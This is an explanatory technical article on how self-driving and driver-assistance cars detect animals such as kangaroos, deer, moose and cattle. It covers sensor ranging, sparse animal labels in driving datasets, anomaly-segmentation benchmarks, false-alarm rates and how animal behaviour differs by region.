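A lidar measures the distance to an animal by timing a pulse of laser light there and back, which takes about 267 billionths of a second if the animal is 40 metres away. Radar does something similar with radio waves. According to Scale AI's page on the nuScenes dataset, the long-range radars on the recording cars have a range of up to 250 metres and measure distance and speed independently in a single cycle. Such a radar would correctly measure a kangaroo in mid-hop as approaching at the speed of the car.

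Stereo vision estimates distance by comparing where the animal appears in the images from two cameras mounted side by side. With cameras 30 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an animal 40 metres away shifts by 7.5 pixels between the images. An error of one pixel would move the estimate to about 35 or 46 metres. Stereo is therefore less precise than lidar at this range, but its error doesn't grow when the animal jumps.

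A single camera can also estimate the time to impact from how fast an object's image grows as the car approaches, without any reference to the ground. *Fast Robust Monocular Depth Estimation for Obstacle Detection with Fully Convolutional Networks* (2016) mentions an earlier method of this kind, which detects obstacles ahead by their change in size between frames. This approach is poorly suited to kangaroos because they stretch and fold with every hop.

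### What Volvo did after 2017

Kevin McCann, managing director of Volvo Australia, expected the company to solve the problem by 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Volvo's self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia's kangaroo* (2017). Volvo doesn't seem to have announced a solution.

The company's owner information suggests that its system for large animals remained narrow. Volvo Cars' *Detection of obstacles with City Safety* describes the ideal large animal for detection as an elk or horse seen directly from the side, standing still or walking slowly, with a clear outline. According to the same page, the system cannot detect large animals that run or move quickly, that are partly hidden, or that face towards or away from the car. A hopping kangaroo would be excluded by its speed alone. Such a list is honest, and useful to a supervising driver who reads it, but the developer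 of an ADS couldn't meet its duty by publishing one, because nobody in the car would be watching for the excluded animals.

Volvo later fitted a lidar to its EX90, an electric SUV introduced in Australia in 2024, and advertised that the sensor could detect something as small and dark as a tyre on a black road 120 metres ahead. The lidar would have dealt with the distance error, but not with the kangaroo's changing shape. Smy's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* reports that Volvo dropped the lidar from the EX90 and its sister model, the ES90, in late 2025. Volvo blamed its supplier for failing to meet its contract and said the cars would be just as safe without the lidar.

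In August 2026 Volvo Cars announced a Large Animal Alert, which lets one car warn others of an animal on or near the road ahead. It covers larger animals such as deer and sheep, according to Autocar's *New Volvos now able to warn other cars of animals, cyclists*. The alert can help only if an earlier car has detected the animal and the animal is still there. Volvo lists the alert for Europe, the US and Canada, but not Australia.

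### Animals in the training data

Measuring the distance to a kangaroo correctly is of limited use if the software has never learned what a kangaroo looks like. Most published research on detectors uses a handful of public driving datasets, which contain few labels for animals.

| Dataset | Where recorded | Labels that cover animals |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | None |
| Cityscapes | Mostly German cities | None of their own; a catch-all for movable things |
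| BDD100K | United States | None among its ten detection classes |
| Waymo Open | US cities | None among its boxes; "bird" and "ground animal" in its pixel labels |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | "Animal" |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | "Dog" and "animal" |
| Mapillary Vistas | Worldwide | "Bird" and "ground animal" |
| India Driving Dataset | Hyderabad and Bangalore | "Animal" |

A dataset can have a label for animals but contain few examples of them. In nuScenes, annotators drew 787 boxes around animals and 208,240 around adult pedestrians, according to *data card nuScenes*. Animals make up 0.07% of all boxes. The number of individual animals is smaller still. Caesar's dataset consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, labeled twice a second, so one dog that stays in view for a whole scene accounts for about 40 boxes, and 20 such dogs could in principle account for all 787.

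Users of the data then drop the few animals in it. Caesar's mapping for the nuScenes contests assigns animals, along with debris, to "void" in both detection and tracking, so a system can win either contest without ever detecting an animal. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) removed the animal class from nuImages, a related collection of still images, because animals were so rare, but kept debris by merging it into a class for road objects. This is sensible when comparing network designs, since a score based on a few dozen examples is mostly noise. But over many papers, researchers end up choosing designs by how well they work on everything except animals.

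Manufacturers have much larger private collections, but outsiders don't know how many animals are in them. Recording animals is slow even on roads where researchers go specifically to find them. *Endangered Alert* (2024) describes a five-month trial in Far North Queensland of a roadside system that detects cassowaries (large flightless birds) and warns approaching drivers. Its cameras recorded over 60,000 vehicles but an average of only 17 cassowaries a week.

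One way round the shortage is to generate synthetic data. In *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks*, Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi (2018) recorded how kangaroos stand, walk and hop, applied the movements to a computer model of a kangaroo, and placed it in simulated highway scenes. They used images in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour, partly because they considered distances from a single ordinary camera less reliable than those from stereo cameras or lidar. They trained the detector on 12,000 of the 17,000 images and tested it on the rest.

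The kangaroo detector had an average precision of 92.1% on the simulated test images and 86.2% on more than 250 real ones, without any training on real kangaroos. A shallower network did nearly as well in simulation, at 89.3%, but fell to 54.7% on the real images, so simulated results alone would not have shown how much the two differed on real images.

The test on real images was also fairly easy. The researchers recorded the images with a Microsoft Kinect, a games-console sensor with a range of a few metres, and every image contained a kangaroo. The result suggests that simulated kangaroos resemble real ones, but it is little evidence of how well the detector would work at highway distances or how often the system would brake for a bush. The detector also processed only nine images a second, so a car travelling at 25 metres per second would move 2.8 metres between images.

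### How an unlabelled animal becomes background

If a training image shows a dog on the roadside but the dataset has no label for dogs, the dog still affects training, because many detectors also learn from the unlabelled parts of an image.

The detector that Saleh and colleagues used proposes regions of the image that might contain an object and gives each a probability p of being a kangaroo. During training, the correct answer for a region is one if it matches a labelled kangaroo and zero if it doesn't. The penalty is −log(p) when the answer is one and −log(1 − p) when it is zero, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. A detector with many classes works in much the same way, with "background" as the correct answer for every region that matches no label.

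The penalty is about 2.3 if the network gives the region around the unlabelled dog a 90% chance of being an object, and about 0.01 if it gives 1%. Training therefore lowers the score for the dog, as it would if the network had mistaken a shrub for a pedestrian, and also lowers the scores of similar-looking regions. A scoring program that has dropped the animal labels likewise discourages engineers from improving dog detection, because it counts each detected dog as a false alarm and so reports a worse result when the network detects more of them.

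This effect is weak in datasets like KITTI and nuScenes, where animals are so rare that a network gets very few such corrections. The network learns what background looks like mostly from millions of patches of grass, hedge and tree trunk, and a brown animal standing among them looks more like those patches than like a car. The effect would be much stronger in recordings from a place with cattle on every road, if the annotators' class list left out cattle. Developers can prevent it by having annotators outline animals and mark them "ignore", so that the network isn't penalized for whatever it predicts there, but someone still has to find the animals.

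Missing labels are also only part of the explanation. MonoDepth has no class list and learned to estimate distances from unlabeled pairs of images. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a dog into a street scene, the network gave the dog's pixels the same distances as the flat road behind it. When they added a dark shadow under the dog, the dog appeared as an obstacle. Cars in KITTI nearly always have a dark shadow beneath them, and the network seems to have learned to rely on the edge such a shadow creates. Methods that need no class label, the subject of the next section, can therefore also inherit gaps from their training data.

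### Small, dark and half hidden

Even with plenty of labelled examples, some animals give the sensors very little to work with.

Small animals occupy few pixels in a camera image, because an object's height in the image is its real height times the focal length, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cat 25 centimetres tall is about 6 pixels tall at 40 metres, while a car at that distance is nearly 40 pixels tall. Lidar has a similar limit. The scanner on the nuScenes cars has 32 beams about 1.3 degrees apart, so at 40 metres the gap between neighbouring beams is about 90 centimetres, and a whole dog can fit inside it. The 787 animal boxes in nuScenes contain 5,385 laser points, an average of about seven each. Newer scanners have much finer spacing, but the number of points on an animal still falls roughly with the square of its distance.

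Small animals have also been a low priority. When asked about cats and dogs, Magnusson told CarAdvice that "for the safety it's not an issue", meaning the safety of the people in the car. Volvo lists both among the animals its system cannot detect.

At night a camera depends on the headlamps to see anything that doesn't carry its own lights. The light that reaches an animal falls with the square of the distance, and so does the area of its image. The camera receives about a sixteenth as much light from a deer at 60 metres as from one at 30, and dipped beams reduce this further because they point down at the road. Detection depends on the contrast between the animal and its background, which is low when a dark coat is against a dark hedge. Volvo warns that its cars may brake late or not at all when contrast is poor.

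Thermal cameras record heat, so they would detect a warm animal against a cold field. According to CarAdvice, Volvo considered infrared but rejected it because of its cost and its lower accuracy in heavy rain. GoAuto had described the prototype as having an infrared night-vision camera with a range of 30 metres. A car at highway speed can't stop in that distance, and the stated aim was to slow it to below 80 km/h before it hit the animal. Saleh and colleagues object that thermal cameras don't measure distance, but that matters less on a car with radar or lidar, which do.

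Volvo says that its system cannot detect a large animal if parts of the body are out of the camera's view, presumably because the software looks for a whole outline. Long grass on a verge typically hides the legs. With a single camera, this can also make a standing deer appear too far away, as happens with a kangaroo in mid-air, because the software may take the lowest visible part of the animal for its feet. If grass hides the lowest 40 centimetres of a deer 40 metres away, software that makes this mistake will estimate the distance as 56 metres.

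The angle of view matters because a deer facing the car looks narrow and upright, unlike one seen from the side. Saleh and colleagues' detector scored 92.5% on kangaroos seen from the side but 72.2% on those seen from behind, and they attribute the gap to having fewer rear views in their data. They also criticise an earlier moose and deer detector because its developers had collected only daylight side views of fully visible animals. Animals feeding along a road face in every direction, and developers of a simulated dataset could easily add the missing views.

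### Beside and under the car

The car's own bodywork can hide animals close to it. If a windscreen camera is 1.4 metres above the road, and the front edge of the bonnet is 1 metre high and 1.5 metres ahead of the camera, the lowest line of sight over the bonnet reaches the road 5.25 metres from the camera. The camera therefore cannot see the first 3.75 metres of road in front of the car, or a cat sitting there. A lidar in the middle of the roof has the same problem at the sides. If it stands 30 centimetres above a roof that is 1.7 metres high and 1.8 metres wide, it cannot see the road within about 5 metres of the doors.

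Robotaxis carry extra cameras and lidars low on the corners and sides to cover the area close to the car. A car with driver assistance may have only parking sensors there. Volvo tells owners that its forward camera has a limited field of vision and may therefore detect large animals late or miss them. None of these sensors covers the road under the car, where KitKat was when the Waymo drove off.

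The public datasets are hard to use for testing whether a car can keep track of an animal that has gone under it, because they consist of recordings from moving cars and cats go under cars that are parked.

### The hardest of ten groups

The collision-warning model in *Beyond the Beep* gives a rough measure of how much additional data can help. The dashcam company Nexar released the model, called BADAS-2.0, in April 2026. It processes two seconds of video at a time and estimates the probability that the car carrying the camera will be in a collision. In the tests, a probability of 75% or more counted as a warning.

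The early-warning score is the percentage of events for which the warning comes before the event. The test set has 888 nine-second clips in ten groups, such as pedestrians, cyclists, fog and animals, with the event always at the six-second mark. Reviewers checked every clip by hand. BADAS-2.0 scored lowest for animals, at 78.9%, up from 66.1% in the previous version. Its next-lowest score was 90.6%, for collisions with infrastructure, and it scored 93.7% for pedestrians.

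Nexar doesn't give the number of animal events, but the percentages for all four of its models fit a total of 109. If that total is right, the old version gave early warning of 72 events and the new one of 86. With so few events, the new version could easily score between about 70% and 86% on a similar test set. The improvement is probably real, since both versions were tested on the same clips, but its size is uncertain.

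Between the two versions, Nexar increased its training set from 40,000 videos to 178,500. It ran the old model over millions of unlabelled drives to find risky moments and searched its archive specifically for animal crossings. The old model had scored 68.8% on infrastructure, almost as low as its score on animals. The new data raised the infrastructure score by 22 percentage points but the animal score by only 13.

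Nexar argues that part of the gap is irreducible because animals often enter the road with almost no warning, however good the detector is. This is plausible, and it fits the Waymo collisions in which an animal came out from behind a parked vehicle, but the paper doesn't measure how large that part is. Nexar could measure it by having people mark the first frame in which each animal is visible and counting the events in which that frame came too late for anyone to react. Some of the rest of the gap may come from low resolution. The model shrinks each frame to 256 by 256 pixels, which leaves a metre-tall deer 60 metres from a typical wide-angle dashcam only two or three pixels high.

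When BADAS-2.0 did give early warning of an animal, the warning came 0.84 seconds ahead on average, compared with 1.32 seconds for pedestrians. Volvo put human reaction time at about 1.2 seconds when it announced its kangaroo research. A supervising driver who waited for the average animal warning would therefore reach the animal before starting to brake. An ADS with the same warning and half a second of processing would have about a third of a second left for braking, enough to slow by roughly 9 km/h.

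## Can a car avoid an animal it cannot name?

To stop for a wombat, a car has to detect that something solid is in its lane and measure how far away it is, but it doesn't have to identify the animal. Engineers call this generic obstacle detection. Several methods do it without a list of object classes, or with a list that a developer can extend by typing a word. They work well on boxes and toys lying in the road, but there is much less evidence on animals, and false alarms limit all of them.

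### Clusters and free space

The simplest method uses only geometry. A lidar scan is a set of points with measured positions. The software fits a ground surface to the lowest points, removes the points on that surface, and groups the rest. DBSCAN, a common algorithm for this, joins points within a set distance of one another and discards points with too few neighbours as noise. Each cluster is an obstacle with a position and an approximate size. Free space is the ground the car can reach without touching a cluster.

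Such a system can detect an animal without being trained on animals, so it is also useful for finding rare objects in old recordings. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that for one part of CODA, a collection of unusual road objects, researchers had people check the lidar clusters that a detector could not classify.

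Clustering needs enough laser points, and animals return few. If the algorithm requires five points within half a metre, the average animal in nuScenes, with about seven points, barely qualifies, and many others fall short. Lowering the minimum makes the algorithm detect spray and drifting leaves as objects. Removing ground points can also remove low animals. A filter that discards everything below 20 centimetres, so that the car doesn't brake for bumps, also discards hedgehogs. The algorithm can also fail to separate an animal from its surroundings, grouping a deer that stands against a hedge with the hedge until the deer steps out.

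### Occupancy grids and networks

An occupancy grid divides the area around the car into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. A laser return from a cell raises its probability, and a pulse that passes through lowers it. If a return is 7/3 times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one, each return usually multiplies the odds that the cell is occupied by 7/3. Three returns in a row would then raise even odds to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%.

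Accumulating evidence in each grid cell over successive scans works for a cow standing in the road. But a deer 1.5 metres long, crossing at 10 metres per second, covers any given spot for only 0.15 seconds. At ten scans a second, the sensor detects it there once or twice, which raises the estimated probability that the cell is occupied to only 70% or 84%. Some grids therefore also estimate a velocity for each cell, so that the evidence moves with the animal.

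An occupancy network is a neural network that learns to fill in such a grid, usually in three dimensions and often from cameras alone. It needs training scenes in which the correct occupancy is known, typically from lidar. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), a survey, describes OVO, a version that copies its features from an image model trained with text. OVO can mark the cells that match any word a user supplies, and it does not need hand-labelled 3D data. But an occupancy network could have the same trouble with a real dog that MonoDepth had with the pasted one, and mark the dog's cells as empty.

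### Pixels that fit no class

Anomaly segmentation starts from a network that assigns every pixel of an image to a class. Most research networks use the 19 classes of the Cityscapes dataset, none of which is an animal. For each pixel the network outputs a probability for each class, and the probabilities add up to one. The simplest anomaly score, which Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, use as a baseline, is

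anomaly score = 1 − highest class probability

Each pixel's score is one minus the highest probability the network gives any class, so a pixel rated 98% road scores 0.02. A pixel on a deer rated 40% vegetation, 35% person and 25% rider scores 0.6. But networks often give one class a high probability even when the object was absent from their training data, and a deer pixel rated 97% vegetation scores only 0.03.

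A newer method, RbA, looks for pixels that every class rejects. Its underlying network proposes many regions and gives each a set of class probabilities. For every pixel, RbA adds up the support q that each class receives from all the regions, and computes

anomaly score = −Σ tanh(q)

where the sum runs over the known classes. A pixel in the middle of a region labelled "road" scores well below zero. A pixel that no class claims scores close to zero, the highest possible value.

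Either method produces a heat map of the image without distances, so the car still needs another sensor or method to locate the object. Researchers also score lidar points in a similar way, and those points already include distance.

Many of the best methods also train on stand-ins for unknown objects, a technique called outlier exposure. Researchers paste objects cut from ordinary photographs into street scenes and train the network to flag them. The photographs often come from COCO, a general image collection whose classes include dogs, sheep, cows, horses and bears. A network may do well on a cow because it was trained on pasted cows, so that result is little evidence that it would flag a tapir. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, also question whether such objects still count as out-of-distribution.

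In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) raise random patches of road surface in a lidar scan into smooth bumps, instead of pasting in objects, and train the network to flag the bumps. When they trained only on points that annotators had left outside the class list, which are mostly things like bins, parking meters and lamps, average precision was 2.09%, against 74.24% for the full method. This is presumably because the network had learned to find street furniture. A smooth bump isn't much like an animal on four thin legs either, and nobody seems to have measured how well training on bumps carries over to animals.

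### Detectors that take words

An ordinary detector ends in a layer with a fixed set of weights for each class. OWL-ViT, a detector from 2022, replaces those weights with numbers computed from text, so a developer can add a class, such as cassowaries, by typing a word or phrase. It builds on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to give matching images and texts similar numerical descriptions. OWL-ViT compares each region of an image with each phrase and outputs boxes with scores.

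Someone still has to choose the words that a detector such as OWL-ViT searches for. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested OWL-ViT on unusual driving scenes, which first required writing a vocabulary that included the anomalies in those scenes. A developer doesn't know in advance what a car will meet, and may not think to list cassowaries. The word "animal" would cover a lot, though probably less reliably for a curled-up pangolin than for a dog.

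*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes software that outlines the road, looks for gaps in the outlined area, and uses CLIP to compare each gap with a phrase for each of the 19 known classes. To reduce false alarms, the software treats a gap as a known object if CLIP is more than 80% confident that it matches one of the phrases. Otherwise it marks the gap as an anomaly.

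A box in the lane appears as a hole in the image area detected as road. A deer stepping off the verge cuts into the edge of that area instead, and the head of an animal taller than the camera appears above the horizon, so the search for holes may miss part or all of the animal. CLIP could also match a brown animal to "vegetation". Matching it to "person" would do less harm, because the car would still avoid it.

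Vision-language models produce text about the whole scene. *UniUGP* (2025), from ByteDance, takes in camera images and an instruction, and outputs written reasoning, a planned path and a generated video of what should happen next. Such a model may have learned from general text that cows move in herds, so a driving dataset would not have to teach it this. Training takes a lot of computing power. UniUGP went through ten million training steps in four stages, on 64 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

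The part of UniUGP that interprets the scene receives images of only 224 by 224 pixels, even smaller than those in Nexar's collision-warning model, so a distant deer would nearly vanish. Different parts of the network generate the text and the path, so a correct sentence about a cow doesn't guarantee that the car will go round it. The researchers drew on the same collections of rare road objects for training and testing, so good results on those collections are weak evidence about how the model handles objects outside its training data.

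### Scores and test sets

Research papers on anomaly segmentation mostly report two figures, average precision and the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). The method being tested gives each pixel or lidar point an anomaly score, and those scoring above a threshold are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall (the share of true obstacle pixels flagged) but usually lowers precision (the share of flagged pixels that are truly obstacles). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

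Counting pixels favours large objects. In one test set, the objects fill between 0.5% and 40% of the image. An elephant that fills 40% of a 1280 by 720 image counts as much as 7,000 distant cats of 50 pixels each, so the missing 5% of pixels could include every small animal. Researchers therefore also score whole objects, but the main road-obstacle benchmark ignores predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. This could exclude a cat at 40 metres, which is about 6 pixels tall.

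Shoeb and colleagues compared 25 results on that benchmark, RoadObstacle21. RbA with outlier exposure ranked first, with an average precision of 95.12% and an FPR95 of 0.08%. The highest-class-probability baseline had an average precision of 15.72% and an FPR95 of 16.60%. The road takes up about 39% of a typical image, so RbA's FPR95 means roughly 650 wrongly flagged pixels per image, about the area of a 25-by-25-pixel square.

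The ranking changes on LostAndFound-NoKnown, the survey's other test set, where PixOOD leads with an average precision of 85.07% and an FPR95 of 4.46%. RbA scores 79.25% and 22.57%. On a different selection of Lost and Found images, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a rise in average precision from 46.0% to 69.5% after its method linked image features to text.

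These scores say little about animals, because few of the test sets contain live ones.

| Test set | Contents | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 images of objects placed on roads | Stuffed toys |
| Lost and Found | Small hazards recorded around Stuttgart | One group of "animals or toys" |
| BDD-Anomaly | Street scenes with some classes held back | None; motorcycles, trains and bicycles |
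| Fishyscapes Static | Objects pasted into street scenes | Pasted birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep |
| WD-Pascal | 70 street scenes with pasted objects | Pasted animals, some incomplete |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 images from the web | Real ones, such as elephants, cows and horses |
| CODA | Unusual objects from four driving datasets | An animal category |
| COOOL | 200 dashcam videos | Real ones, including kangaroos and wild boars |

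The best comparison comes from Yan and Elger, who tested the same method on placed obstacles and on RoadAnomaly, an earlier set of 60 images showing animals, rocks and debris. Average precision was 93.15% on the obstacles and 75.28% on RoadAnomaly. FPR95, the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged when the method detects 95% of anomalous ones, was 0.41% on the obstacles and 28.89% on RoadAnomaly. RbA with outlier exposure did better on RoadAnomaly, with an average precision of 85.42% and an FPR95 of 6.92%.

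The drop can't be attributed to animals alone. RoadAnomaly scores cover the whole image, not just the road, and Shoeb and colleagues left the dataset out of their survey because its camera positions differ so much from a car's. Yan and Elger don't give a separate score for animals, though one would be easy to calculate and much more informative.

*COOOL* (2024), short for "Challenge Of Out-Of-Label", is closer to real driving and is for testing only. *2COOOL* (2025), the outline of a follow-up workshop, describes the kangaroos and boars in COOOL as typically absent from training data. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports more than 40,000 annotated boxes around animals in COOOL, compared with 787 in nuScenes. Animals are boxed in every frame, so one animal again accounts for many of the boxes. The same paper calls the videos relatively low in quality, whereas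 *COOOL* calls them high-resolution.

The main lidar test is *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025), a dataset recorded with real road hazards and placed objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. On its hidden test set, Li and colleagues raised average precision from 5.17% to 61.31%, with a false-positive rate of 3.30% at 95% recall (FPR95). But when they clustered the flagged points into objects, they recovered only 25.58% of the objects, no more than an older method that produced many more false detections. Their method outlines objects imprecisely, so it may have detected some of the others but outlined them too poorly to count.

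### Sorting objects by harm

Taha and colleagues propose dropping types altogether and training a detector to label every object "harmful" or "harmless" to the car. Their rule for harm depends only on position. They draw a danger zone ahead of the car, about as wide as the lane and turned by the steering angle, with a length in metres of

length = 2 × speed (in metres per second) + a minimum safe distance

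An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. The detector combines a camera and a lidar. It receives the speed and steering angle but not the zone, so it has to learn the rule from labelled examples.

The researchers trained it on 33,802 samples from the driving simulator CARLA and tested it on 6,351 others, which included 11 kinds of object absent from the training data. The scores below are average precision, where 1 is perfect.

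| Test | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects only | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Familiar and unseen objects together | 0.715 | 0.723 |
| Unseen objects, counting every false detection | 0.652 | 0.345 |
| Unseen objects, counting only wrong labels | 0.714 | 0.725 |

The detector therefore found and labelled many objects of kinds it had never seen. The 0.345 is low mostly because the detector reported background as harmless objects, an error that wouldn't make a car brake. Its most common labelling mistake was to call an object harmful one or two frames too early, which is fairly safe.

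None of the 11 unseen objects was an animal. They included a barrel, a mailbox, a hay bale and a shopping bag, which don't move on their own as an animal does. Under the rule, a deer on the verge two metres from the lane counts as harmless until it enters the zone, and by then it may be too late to avoid it. The zone also grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 25 metres per second the zone is 50 metres long plus the minimum safe distance, and the car in the earlier deer example needs 57 metres to stop. The rule also treats a bag and a boulder in the same place as equally harmful, so the car would brake for both.

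Taha and colleagues present the rule as a first step. A better version would include the object's likely movement and weight. Both depend largely on what the object is, so the detector would again need some of the classification it was meant to avoid.

### Unknown animals in camera traps

*Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether software can recognise that an animal is unfamiliar. The researchers trained classifiers on Africa's "Big Five" (buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino). They then added 5,000 images each of impala, zebra, cheetah, giraffe, wildebeest and hippo, which the software was supposed to mark as unknown.

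One of their methods predicts an animal's species in two ways. A trained classifier picks a species, and a second step picks the species whose average features are closest to those of the image. If the two predictions disagree, the method marks the animal as unknown.

The researchers compared this with existing methods using AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random unknown animal as less familiar than a random known one. Guessing scores 0.5. GROOD, an existing method, had the best result at 0.824, but still misranked about one pair in six. It used features from a network trained on ImageNet, a general photo collection. With features from SpeciesNet, a model trained on over 60 million wildlife images, no method exceeded 0.588.

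ImageNet has categories for zebras, impalas, cheetahs and hippos, so the network behind the best result had probably been trained on images of some of the "unknown" species. Its advantage over SpeciesNet therefore may not hold for an animal missing from both collections.

The images are also weaker evidence for driving. They came from camera traps, which stand still and take a picture when an animal passes. Another program, MegaDetector, had already found each animal and cropped the picture around it, but finding the animal is the hard part for a car. Any animals MegaDetector missed were left out of the test. The software only had to tell one animal from another, and mistaking a zebra for a buffalo matters little if the car brakes for both. The test did not measure how often the software would mistake an animal for part of the road, which could be fatal.

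### False alarms

A method that flags anything unusual will flag tar patches, puddles and manhole covers. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) added camera images to an existing lidar method, which cut the number of wrongly flagged points at 95% recall from 67.54 million to 20.55 million over 1,960 scans. That still left about 10,500 per scan, 97% of them on the road surface, and only about one flagged point in 250 belonged to a real hazard. Li and colleagues' method, which had a false positive rate of 1.43% at the same recall on the same dataset, would wrongly flag about 1,400 points per scan.

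Clustering removes many stray points, but the driver behind cares how often the whole system brakes for nothing. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so one false alarm per 100,000 frames means one about every 2.8 hours. If robotaxis average 20 mph, a fleet driving 3.9 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have about 70,000 false alarms a week. If each car met an animal in its path once every 1,000 hours, 360 alarms would be false for every one that was real.

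Cutting false alarms to one every 10,000 hours would take an error rate of one in 360 million frames. RoadObstacle21 has 327 test images, too few to verify a rate that low. A system that raised a false alarm in one of every 200 images on average would still have about a one-in-five chance of getting through all 327 without one. Chan and colleagues write that certifying a system for use would require "at least a larger dataset".

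Requiring several detections in a row filters out fewer false alarms than it would if errors in different frames were independent. A puddle that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next. If false alarms occurred independently in one frame in 1,000, three in a row would begin only once in a billion frames, or about every 28,000 hours.

Choosing a detection threshold that gives fewer false alarms means missing more animals. Shoeb and colleagues point out that average precision hides this choice because it covers all thresholds at once. RoadObstacle21's scores for whole objects use each method's best threshold, chosen using the correct answers. A developer rarely has enough labelled examples of unknown objects to choose a threshold this way, and for some methods a small change in the threshold makes a large difference.

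### What a name is for

If an animal is already standing in the lane and the car can stop, the car hardly needs to identify it. Identifying the animal becomes useful when it is beside the road, because the car has to predict whether it will move.

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second and detects an unnamed object a metre tall on the verge, 57 metres ahead. The car will reach it in 2.3 seconds. A letterbox will still be there, but a deer running at 10 metres per second could cover 23 metres in that time. If the software treats unnamed objects as stationary, it will fail to predict the movement of a deer that runs. If it allows for the chance that any of them might run, it has to treat every unnamed object within 23 metres of the lane as a possible collision, and the car could hardly drive down a country road. Tracking doesn't help with a deer that is standing still, because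 its measured speed is zero, the same as the letterbox's.

Shoeb and colleagues note that a car needs to respond differently to an animal than to lost cargo, but they find hardly any research on how an unknown object might behave or how detecting one should affect the car's plans.

Even a general name such as "animal" would distinguish a deer from a letterbox, and a rough size would help to distinguish it from a hedgehog. With a more specific name, the software could also account for habits, such as whether the animal tends to freeze or bolt and whether others are likely to follow it. Without any name, the software could still assume that anything that has moved by itself can move again. That would cover a grazing deer that takes a step, but not one that has stood still since it came into view.

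## How does the problem change from one region to another?

Identifying an animal helps a car predict what it will do, but the animals on the road and their habits vary by region. A deer on a verge in Pennsylvania may bolt across the road within a second or two, while a cow in an Indian city may lie in the road all afternoon. An animal that developers rarely record in one country can be common on the roads of another. Good results with California's animals are therefore limited evidence of how a car will handle animals in Finland or Saudi Arabia.

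### Size, gait and habits

The weights and heights below are rough figures for adults.

| Region | Animal | Weight | Height | Behaviour on roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | White-tailed deer | 50–130 kg | 0.9 m at the shoulder | Most active at dawn and dusk; freezes or bolts; others often follow |
| Nordic countries | Moose | 300–500 kg | 1.7–2 m at the shoulder | Mostly dusk to dawn; alone or with a calf; often slow to flee |
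| Nordic countries | Reindeer | 60–180 kg | 1 m at the shoulder | Moves in herds; lingers on the road |
| Australia | Eastern grey kangaroo | 30–65 kg | 1.5 m upright | Mostly dusk to dawn; hops; changes direction suddenly |
| Australia | Common wombat | 20–35 kg | 0.35 m at the shoulder | Mostly at night; usually walks, alone |
| India | Cattle | 200–400 kg | 1.2 m at the shoulder | At any hour; stands or lies in the road |
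| India | Street dog | 10–20 kg | 0.5 m at the shoulder | At any hour; often in packs; may sleep in the road or chase vehicles |
| Gulf | Camel | 400–600 kg | 1.8–2 m at the shoulder | Loose groups; walks slowly; hard to see at night |

Moose and camels are dangerous to hit mainly because of their long legs. The front of a car hits the legs and passes under the body, which then lands on the windscreen and roof, above the parts of the car that absorb the impact.

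Long legs also make these animals harder for a camera to see at night. If a headlamp is 65 centimetres above the road and the upper edge of its dipped beam drops one centimetre per metre, the edge is only 25 centimetres off the ground at 40 metres. The beam then lights most of a wombat but only the shins of a moose or camel. Real headlamps reach higher on the kerb side and some light spills upwards, but the camera still gets its best view of the legs, the least recognisable part of the animal, whereas lidar would detect the whole body.

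Kangaroos are hard to track as well as to measure. RSPCA Australia's *What can be done about wildlife vehicle collisions?* warns drivers that a kangaroo near the road may jump into their path or suddenly change direction. If a kangaroo crossing at 8 metres per second turns at a right angle without slowing, a second later it is about 11 metres from where a tracker that assumes constant speed and direction would place it.

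Reindeer often travel in groups, so a car can track the first animal perfectly and still hit a later one. Software that sets off as soon as its path is clear would need some reason to expect more animals, and the only clue may be that the first one was a reindeer. Cattle in an Indian street pose nearly the opposite problem. They are easy to predict because they hardly move, but a car that waits for them to clear the road, as it might for a deer, could wait for hours.

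Latitude also affects how practical it is to avoid animals by restricting driving hours. A developer in Texas could reduce encounters with deer by keeping its cars off rural roads between dusk and dawn. In the far north of Finland, the sun stays below the horizon for weeks in midwinter, so the same restriction would keep the cars off rural roads for weeks.

### Counting collisions

The insurer State Farm estimates that American drivers make close to two million insurance claims a year after hitting animals, mostly deer. About 200 people a year die in such crashes, according to federal records. In Sweden, police register more than 60,000 wildlife collisions a year. Roughly three-quarters involve roe deer, which weigh only 20 to 30 kilograms, and 5,000 to 6,000 involve moose. These collisions usually kill fewer than ten people a year. In Finland, vehicles kill around 4,000 reindeer a year.

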